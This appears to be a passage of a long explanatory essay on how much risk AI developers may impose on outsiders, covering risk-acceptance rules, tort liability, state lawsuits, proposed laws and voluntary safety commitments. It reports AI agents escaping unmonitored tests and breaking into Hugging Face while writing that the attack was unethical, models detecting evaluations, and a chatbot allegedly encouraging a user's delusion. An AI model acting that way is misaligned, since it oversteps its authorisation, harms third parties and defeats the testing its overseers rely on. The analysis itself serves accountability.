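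A very low risk estimate is especially suspect if it comes from multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves in one factory, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is one in a billion only if they fail independently, but a single fire could destroy them all. Similarly, one badly configured test in an AI laboratory could leave an agent with internet access and no monitor.

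### A ceiling on risk

Another weakness of using expected harm as the rule is that it allows any level of danger to one person if others gain enough. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's regulator of workplace safety, therefore starts by setting a limit on the risk to any one person.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) divides risks into three regions. For members of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, people may tolerate the risk in exchange for its benefits, but whoever creates it must keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

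"Reasonably practicable" is a demanding standard in British law. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment under which an owner may refuse a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. So a precaution that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents is still compulsory. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but its inspectors have rules of thumb. For risks to the public, the cost of a required precaution can be up to twice the benefit when the risk is low and ten times the benefit when it is high.

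If the $10 billion accident would cause only financial losses, HSE's ceilings on deaths don't apply, but a developer could still use the test of gross disproportion. With a factor of 2, the developer would have to pause if doing so lowered the chance of the accident by at least 0.5 percentage points. With a factor of 10, the threshold falls to 0.1 percentage points, the lowest estimate in the table, so the developer would have to pause under any of the three estimates.

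The rule is even stricter if the accident would kill people. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If a pause lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points, that chance must have been at least 1 in 1,000, which over a year is at least five times HSE's limit. The developer would have to bring the risk below the limit or abandon the activity, and could not use the $100 million cost as an excuse. However, HSE designed this criterion for major industrial sites such as chemical plants, and warns that it may not suit very different risks.

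A high disproportion factor doesn't justify unlimited spending. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300 at 2003 values. Even with a factor of 10, the company wouldn't have to spend more than about £93,000.

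The checklist also shows how a developer might exaggerate the cost of a pause. HSE distinguishes lost production from delayed production. Oil that stays in the ground during repairs is still there afterwards, so the company may count little more than the interest on the delayed income. If the developer's $100 million were income that arrived three months late, the interest at 3.5% a year would be less than $1 million. A pause could cost an AI developer more than interest, though, because competitors may overtake its model in the meantime. The developer would have to show how much of its $100 million was lost rather than delayed.

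HSE counts only costs to whoever creates the risk, so this comparison omits the patients who might wait longer for a treatment. HSE partly addresses this omission in its broader guidance, which considers whether a precaution creates new dangers. For example, banning one solvent may lead factories to use a more hazardous one.

### What a limit for AI would need

HSE says it still relies on the framework it published in 1988 and has not changed its principles. AI developers have nothing as explicit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the numerical limits in Britain's nuclear industry with the capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks. A nuclear limit sets the maximum probability of a death per year of a plant's operation, whereas a capability threshold does not specify how likely harm to someone is.

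Those thresholds still contain a judgement about acceptable risk, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes, but they leave it implicit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reviewers scored one developer 4% on setting its risk tolerance. The developer had promised in its framework to bring risks to an "acceptable" level but had not defined that level. The reviewers wanted a maximum for each type of risk, stated as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

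A developer that set a numerical limit on risk would also have to say what the limit applies to, which is harder than choosing the number. If five developers each impose a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk on the same people, those people face a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000, so third parties need a limit on the total. Many developers instead judge the risk that their model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises them for choosing different baselines. If the baseline is the previous model, each new model could add only a little risk while the total kept rising.

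The developer would then need evidence that it was below the limit. Nuclear engineers can use failure records for pumps and valves, and HSE often avoids detailed calculation by requiring established good practice. AI developers have few such records, and good practice in AI is still changing. Until both improve, a numerical limit might be most useful for frequent, smaller accidents, such as agents accessing systems without permission, because developers can count them.

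*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) considers using HSE's approach in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It notes that a risk assessment might treat the severity of an existential catastrophe as infinite, and suggests that the test of gross disproportion eases this problem. But the test cannot do so alone, because if the harm is infinite, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite sacrifice, and no sacrifice is ever disproportionate. A developer would also need a finite measure of harm or a probability below which it could stop reducing the risk.

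HSE's ceiling on individual risk does apply to extinction, since a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that everyone dies is also a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk to each person. Bostrom's timing model can favour launching at a risk of almost 18%, which would be far above that ceiling.

### Imposing a risk on people who do not share the gain

Cost-benefit analysis would give the same answer if outsiders paid the $100 million and the developer suffered the $10 billion loss. Many philosophers think this is a mistake. Even when the odds are good, a person may not gamble with her neighbour's savings and keep the winnings, though she may gamble with her own.

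In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition because a driver endangers other people but also accepts danger from them, and nearly everyone benefits from being able to travel.

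Outsiders may benefit in the same way, since AI may one day cure their diseases. That possibility could justify some of the risk from developing AI, but not a risk that the developer could easily avoid. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's decision to run its cybersecurity tests without monitors. The fair comparison is between the same research with and without the precaution.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick examined whether paying victims could make such a risk acceptable. He saw two problems with letting people do anything to others as long as they paid afterwards. First, everyone would live in fear of being harmed, including people who never were and so received no payment. Second, if victims received only enough to cover their losses, whoever imposed the risk would keep all the gain. If a developer needed permission in advance, outsiders could ask for a share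 of that gain.

Nozick also recognised that forbidding every risky act would make normal life impossible. A theory of rights therefore needs a threshold below which imposing a risk doesn't violate rights. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, cites Nozick among those who pointed out how difficult it is to set one, and finds that attempts to do so have not got beyond philosophical sketches. *Risk Ethics* notes that requiring everyone's actual consent would give everyone a veto, so that doesn't solve the problem either.

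Under contractualism, an action is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that someone could reasonably reject, given how much the alternatives would burden others. This test replaces actual consent. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints do not add up to outweigh one large one.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Johann Frick (2015) applies this test before anyone knows who will be harmed, and discounts each person's possible loss by its probability. Suppose the $10 billion accident would cost 10,000 small businesses $1 million each, while the pause would cost a million shareholders $100 each. If the pause lowers the risk by one percentage point, it saves each business an expected $10,000. Measured in money, a business's complaint against carrying on is then 100 times as large as a shareholder's complaint against pausing, so under this test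 the developer should pause. The developer should still pause if doing so lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, even though the pause would then fail a cost-benefit analysis.

The test protects people less when a loss is spread thinly. If the same accident would cost a billion people $10 each, a one-point reduction saves each of them 10 cents. That is much less than a shareholder's $100, so the developer could carry on.

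Some contractualists say the loss should not be discounted when it is almost certain that somebody will suffer it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris falling from an aeroplane. If ten million people live under flight paths and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury, about ten will be injured. The farmer's arm matters more than any one passenger's convenience, so this stricter version of contractualism seems to forbid air travel, and it would forbid much else in ordinary life for the same reason.

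Endörfer thinks compensation can make the stricter version less prohibitive. He objects that the farmer is owed too little under Frick's kind of contractualism. If we discount the injury by its probability, we can also discount the compensation, which would reduce $1 million for an arm to $1.

If 5,000 AI agents each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into a stranger's computer, at least one break-in is more than 99% likely, so the stricter version counts the victim's loss in full. But a single catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening is not foreseeable in Endörfer's sense, so even this version may discount it. The theory is therefore strictest about routine accidents, which is surprising because a developer can at least set money aside for their victims but could not compensate people killed in a catastrophe.

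### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to let a similar harm happen. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers hurrying to save five people from drowning. They may drive past one other person who needs rescue, but they may not drive over someone lying in the road to reach the five, even though one person dies in either case.

The distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it can change whether a pause is justified. Suppose a $100 million pause would prevent an expected $120 million of harm by the developer's own agents, but would also delay a product that would have prevented $50 million of harm to other people from disease. The pause costs $150 million and saves $120 million, so it fails a cost-benefit test. If harm the developer does counts twice as much as harm it fails to prevent, the pause saves the equivalent of $240 million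 and is worthwhile.

The distinction between causing harm and allowing it doesn't determine whether harm we cause should count twice as much or ten times as much. Many people who accept the distinction also believe that saving enough lives can outweigh it. Others reject it because a victim who is left to die is no better off than one who is killed.

The distinction is also less clear for other kinds of AI harm. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal does the harm, but the developer supplied the tool and perhaps could have foreseen this use. The developer's responsibility seems to lie between that of an attacker and that of someone who fails to help. A pause can also come close to doing harm if the developer suddenly switches off a system that hospitals rely on.

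### Precaution that does not forbid everything

Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. Its crudest form forbids any action that might cause a disaster. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued, this is self-defeating because precautions can cause disasters too. If continued training might lead to a catastrophe and a pause might delay a vaccine, this form of the principle forbids both.

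HSE's guidance suggests a more useful version, in which the developer should take precautions without waiting for proof if an activity could credibly cause severe harm. The precautions should be stricter when the uncertainty is greater or the harm would be irreversible, and the developer should also examine the dangers of the precautions themselves.

People often treat evidence this way in practice. A scientist wants much stronger evidence before announcing a discovery than an airline needs before delaying a flight. If mechanics suspect a serious engine defect, the airline delays the flight because a needless delay is a smaller mistake than a crash. For the same reason, an AI developer can investigate an agent's first unauthorised connection without waiting to establish how often it happens.

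The $100 million pause would pass this test if a credible accident could do permanent damage, such as releasing a dangerous model that people could copy indefinitely, and if the pause did little lasting harm. The developer would not need to know whether the pause reduced the risk by 0.1 points or 10, but it would need a reason to call the accident credible, because people can invent a disastrous story about almost any technology.

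Precaution gives less guidance when waiting is also dangerous, because a death from delayed treatment is as irreversible as a death from an accident. The principle then favours reversible precautions that produce information, such as a short pause to run a particular test. It gives weaker support to a long halt with no test planned, and it doesn't determine how many patients' lives a reduction in catastrophic risk is worth. HSE itself warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse to put off a decision.

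### Where the rules agree and where they part

All the rules favour cheap measures against harm that a developer would do directly. Monitoring a set of tests that costs $1 million would add about $200,000, and the expected saving can easily exceed that. The cost is far from grossly disproportionate, the outsiders gain nothing from going unprotected, and monitoring the tests harms nobody else. If the developer prevents the accident, a rival is unlikely to cause the same one.

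The rules differ most on tiny chances of enormous harm. A one in a million yearly chance of human extinction exposes each person to a risk of death at the edge of what HSE considers broadly acceptable. But eliminating that chance for one year would save an expected 8,200 of the 8.2 billion people now alive. At the £1 million per life that HSE used in 2001, humanity as a whole should pay up to £8.2 billion to do so, even though each person could reasonably ignore the risk.

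The rules also give different answers when one group benefits and another is at risk, as with xAI's gas turbines. If opening a data centre months earlier is worth enough to its owner and users, cost-benefit analysis can justify the turbines despite the neighbours' illnesses. Hansson's rule permits them only if the arrangement also works to the neighbours' advantage. HSE's ceiling would protect the neighbours from a high risk of death, but they could still bear lower risks mainly for other people's benefit.

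A developer could combine the rules. It would first rule out risks above a ceiling, then take every precaution unless the capability or speed lost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and finally check whether the people still at risk shared the gain. For ordinary accidents, this seems better than any one rule, but the developer would still have to decide where to set the ceiling and how much disproportion counts as gross.

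### Who may choose for the people at risk

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) begins by identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it. One person can have more than one of these roles, and some combinations are ethically suspect. In the $100 million example, the developer decides and benefits, while outsiders are only exposed. Even an honest developer might choose a favourable estimate from the table without noticing its own bias.

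HSE's limits came from a more public process. The criterion for accidents that kill 50 people goes back to studies of industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the reports, and after improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

The public may also want more protection than the risk alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the authorities consulted the public on licensing companies that run adventure activities. Deaths had been rare, and Britain normally required such licences only for much more dangerous work. People wanted the licences anyway, because they expected a very high standard of care from anyone in charge of children. The rules took effect in 1996.

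A legislature can set a ceiling on the risk from AI on behalf of people who could never negotiate with a developer individually. The developer could still be more careful than the law required, but it would no longer decide alone how much danger outsiders should accept. However, a national legislature represents only some of those outsiders. An American company's agents might enter an Australian health agency's website, for example, and the Australians affected would have no vote in the United States.

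## What does the law require, and who pays for the harm?

No American legislature has set a numerical limit on the risk an AI developer may impose on third parties. People harmed by an AI system therefore depend mainly on *tort law*, which lets a court order whoever wrongfully caused a loss to pay for it.

Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a small web-hosting company. It deletes files and disables the company's servers for two days. A shop that sells through one of those servers loses $50,000 in sales. Neither business has dealt with the developer before, and both want the developer to pay for their losses.

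### Suing for negligence

*Negligence* is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The hosting company would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss that courts compensate.

The duty is probably the easiest part to establish. A California State Assembly bill analysis restates the state's general rule that everyone must avoid injuring other people or their property, even without a contract between them. The developer's own software did the damage, so the hosting company is not asking the developer to control a stranger.

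A court can decide whether the developer was careless by weighing the burden of a precaution against the expected harm, as Judge Hand did with the barge. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, the victim could point out that OpenAI ran the tests without its monitors and resumed them after earlier warnings. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. A developer might reply that its competitors took no more care. That would help its case but not decide it, because Hand held in a 1932 case about tugs that met a storm without working radios that a whole industry can be careless.

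The developer holds most of the evidence. A lawsuit can force the company to hand over documents, but even a state may struggle to get them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to California, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A small hosting company would have less money and fewer powers than a state.

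Since 1 January 2026, a new section of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Zaharoff, 2026). A developer can still argue that something else caused the harm, such as a password that the hosting company left exposed. California courts also reduce an award in proportion to the victim's own fault, so a company that was 20% responsible for its own $1 million loss would receive $800,000.

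The shop has a bigger problem, because negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of residents from their homes. The leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. If a court accepts that deleted files are damaged property, the hosting company can recover their value and the income it lost as a result. The shop would probably recover none of its $50,000 loss from the developer.

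Courts draw this line because one accident can cause an almost endless chain of financial losses. For AI developers, the line could exclude most of the harm from liability. If an AI agent disabled a cloud provider that thousands of firms rely on, nearly all the losses would be lost sales and wasted working time.

### When nobody meant to break in

Computer-crime law covers some harms that negligence law does not. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim can sue over losses of at least $5,000, including the cost of investigating a break-in. But the Act prohibits *intentional* access without authorisation. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

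Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that, a court could often treat the employee's knowledge as the employer's. But American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. Dickinson Wright thinks this hurts companies because they can't blame their own tools. It may help them on intent, however, because a tool has no knowledge for a court to attribute to its owner.

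The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is testing California's version of the law. Its complaint of 29 September alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone or something else to do so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI had received earlier warnings about its agents. But a company can know that its agents have reached the internet without knowing that they are inside Hugging Face, so LASST may have to persuade the court that the warnings were enough to prove the second.

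LASST must also show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the breach. It does not claim that anyone hacked it, as California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) notes. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

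Even if LASST wins, Hugging Face will receive nothing, because LASST is asking for court orders rather than damages. Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, attributes that decision to "structural reasons". A platform that depends on AI developers may well have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with them. Liability does little to change a developer's behaviour if the developer's most obvious victims would rather not sue.

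### Paying without proof of fault

Under *strict liability*, whoever causes the harm is legally responsible for it regardless of the care taken. To compare this with negligence, suppose a developer plans a test in which an accident would do $100 million of harm to outsiders. The figures are invented:

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
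| None | $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Monitoring | $2 million | 4% | $4 million | $6 million |
| Monitoring and an isolated network | $5 million | 2% | $2 million | $7 million |

Monitoring alone has the lowest total cost. Under negligence, a court that weighs costs against harm would require only monitoring. The developer spends $2 million and owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, so outsiders bear the remaining $4 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer also pays for the accidents that monitoring doesn't prevent. It still chooses monitoring, because its total of $6 million is lower than it would be with any other choice.

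Whether the test goes ahead can depend on the liability rule. If the test is worth $5 million to the developer, the developer will run it under negligence, where it costs $2 million, but cancel it under strict liability, where it costs $6 million. Strict liability is therefore more likely to make a developer give up capability or speed when its work is dangerous even with reasonable care.

Strict liability works less well when victims can't recover their full losses. Suppose developers end up paying for only a quarter of the harm, because the rest is purely financial or nobody traces it to them. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $2.5 million without precautions and $3 million with monitoring, so it does not monitor. Under negligence, it still monitors, because spending $2 million frees it from $2.5 million of expected damages. This assumes the court counts all the harm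 when it decides what care was reasonable.

Critics of strict liability object that it makes even careful developers pay for harm and may deter research that would mostly benefit other people. A negligence rule spares careful developers, but it requires judges and juries to decide which precautions were reasonable in a field with little settled practice.

American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, limits the category to activities that are not in common usage and that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the development of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. The Hugging Face breach fits the category poorly because it mostly involved stolen data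 and credentials rather than physical harm, and because OpenAI's own analysis suggests that ordinary monitoring would have given more than a day's warning.

Manufacturers are also strictly liable for defective products, and in California an injured bystander can sue as well as the buyer. This does little for victims of a training accident, because an unsold research model is probably not a product on the market. For systems on sale, developers argue that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*, by Harrison Dupré, describes a May 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The defendants later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

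The proposed AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would rely on the threat of liability, rather than prescribing particular precautions, to make developers build safer systems. Calling product liability "strict" can be misleading, because courts often judge a product's design by comparing its risks with its benefits and with safer alternatives, which is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care.

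### When a user harms someone else

Outsiders have a harder case against a developer when a user hurt them, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from others. Lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, may show whether AI developers are an exception. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people there. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police, and the attacker later opened a second account.

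Victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district are among the plaintiffs in 41 suits. They say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for notifying the police.

OpenAI asked the court on 18 November to dismiss the suits. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) sets out its arguments. California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but OpenAI argues that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that ChatGPT is a service and that the US Constitution protects its conversations as speech. It says that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

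A duty to warn would require little computing power, but developers would need people to review alarming conversations, and police would visit some harmless users. If the court recognises such a duty, the threshold for reporting will matter as much as the duty itself.

The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims anything. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the parties to make most of the chat records public by 8 December. She rejected OpenAI's arguments for secrecy but allowed it to hide instructions for making weapons, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI has also asked to move the case to British Columbia, and the judge was due to hear that request on 17 December.

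In another case, Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court, describing her as "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT" (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), and her son's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI argued that the state case should displace the federal one, but in April 2026 a judge let both continue. He reasoned that encouraging harm to a third party is not necessarily the same issue as encouraging self-harm (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for either.

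In April, a woman sued OpenAI, saying her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order added almost no burden.

### Suits by states

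A state can sue when individual victims cannot afford to or do not want to. California has sued over OpenAI's agents, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state says outsiders should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

For unfair competition, California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so times OpenAI lost control of its agents, the two named defendants would owe

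$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000$$

which is less than OpenAI reportedly spends in a day on searching its old logs. The court could count far more violations, for example by including misleading statements about safety. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models, according to IBTimes UK, and either order could cost much more than the penalties. No court had ruled on these claims when California filed them in November.

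At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Florida has asked for the strictest limits on development. On 28 September it requested a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party (National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*). If a court granted the order, OpenAI would have to slow development before the state had proved its case at trial.

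The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny, the inquiry concerns potential harm to consumers. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could challenge a developer that exaggerates its safeguards, which would indirectly help third parties. However, an investigation can end without any accusation.

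### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, a bill that would address the problem of intent. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop hacking offences by operators or developers.

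Under the bill, a company's liability would depend on what it knew and what it did to prevent a break-in, not on whether it intended one. This standard resembles negligence, but executives could face prison, as Murphy emphasised. OpenAI would have had trouble denying that it knew its models could hack, since the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach were meant to measure that ability. Without the words "had reason to know" in the bill, a developer could protect itself by not testing.

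How much a developer would have to spend depends on which safeguards courts consider reasonable. If courts required only what most companies already do, spending might change little. If they required isolated networks for every test of a capable agent, developers would have to accept the costs and delays that OpenAI accepted only after its agents had escaped.

Hawley expects developers to "pay a little bit more attention" once they know they are liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. This is plausible but untested. The bill was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November, and its prospects are uncertain because President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI.

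### Contracts and insurance

A developer can try to use contracts to pass the cost of accidents to the businesses that use its agents. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Such a clause cannot bind someone who didn't sign it. If a retailer's agent damages a stranger's server, the stranger can still sue both the retailer and the developer. The contract affects which of them ultimately pays. Software contracts also commonly limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. A retailer that pays $60,000 a year and owes the stranger $2 million might recover no more than $60,000 from the developer, even if a flaw in the model caused the damage.

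Shifting liability to the customer can be reasonable when the customer controls the danger, for instance by deciding which passwords the agent receives. It works badly when only the developer could have prevented the accident, and in a training accident there is no customer to take the blame. The AI LEAD Act includes a title on "unconscionable" limits to liability, so its sponsors evidently see a problem with some of these contract terms.

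Insurance could spread the cost, but insurers worry that a single flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would have applied to claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. A victim's own cybersecurity policy may pay for investigating and repairing a break-in, regardless of who or what caused it, but then third parties are paying, through their premiums, for protection against the developer's agents.

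The same newspaper reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 3% of a $10 billion accident.

### Duties before anyone is hurt

Some laws impose duties on developers before an accident. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

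The duty to reduce risk can require a developer to hold back a model. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each developer largely decides what counts as acceptable, but the European Commission can demand further safeguards and, if necessary, restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

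The Act mostly excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exclusion could cover a model its developer never meant to release, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced most of the bill with duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, modelled on California's law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

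California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is also mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Unlike the EU's rules, it explicitly covers the catastrophic risks of models that a developer uses only internally. But it counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must report losing control of an agent if this causes death or bodily injury. They would generally have to report a break-in that hurts nobody only if a model deceived its own developer to evade control, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

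SB 53 can still make a developer give up capability or speed, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer promises in its framework to stop development at a certain capability threshold, continuing past it is a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. If pausing would cost the developer $100 million, that penalty alone is a weak reason to stop. The developer can also change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

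## Do voluntary commitments hold when they become expensive?

A $1 million penalty is small compared with what a leading developer earns by going ahead. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If delaying a new model by four weeks reduced revenue over that period by a tenth, Anthropic would lose about $516 million. A developer that keeps a promise at that cost must have reasons other than avoiding the penalty.

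### What makes a promise bind

A binding commitment needs a clear trigger, a required action, someone who can check compliance and a consequence for breaking it. For example, a developer might promise to withhold any model that can break into a well-defended network until an outside firm has tested its safeguards. That promise has a trigger and an action, but it constrains the developer very little if nobody else can see the test results or if the developer loses nothing by ignoring them.

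Let $C$ be the cost of keeping a promise, $q$ the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and $F$ what the developer would lose if they did. A developer that cares only about money keeps the promise when

$$C < qF$$

Suppose a developer has promised to pause, pausing would cost $100 million, and getting caught breaking the promise would cost $300 million in lost business. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, the developer expects to lose $60 million by breaking the promise, so it doesn't pause. If the chance is 40%, the expected loss is $120 million, so it pauses. Better checking can therefore make a developer keep its promise even if the loss from getting caught stays the same.

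Developers do care about things besides money, and some will keep promises even when doing so is against their financial interest. But they can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it before its conditions are met, so a commitment binds them only as far as they want to avoid the embarrassment of changing it publicly.

### Seoul, company frameworks and the White House accord

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. This requirement is very strict, but each company sets its own level, no inspector checks compliance, and the text contains no penalty.

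The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025, a promise that was much easier to check. Later that year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found only 12 frameworks to score. xAI published a draft on time and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. Publishing a document costs very little, so expense cannot explain these lapses, and the companies probably expected no serious consequence.

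The frameworks usually have clearer triggers than the Seoul text, because developers tie those triggers to capability test results. But the developer generally runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The trigger can also fail without anyone breaking a promise. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft prospectus in which Anthropic admitted that models may detect when it is testing them, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

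Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. An auditor would provide some of the checking that the Seoul commitments lack. But an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with a standard, and appointing one does not oblige the company to hold back a dangerous model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

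### What a public benefit corporation may and must do

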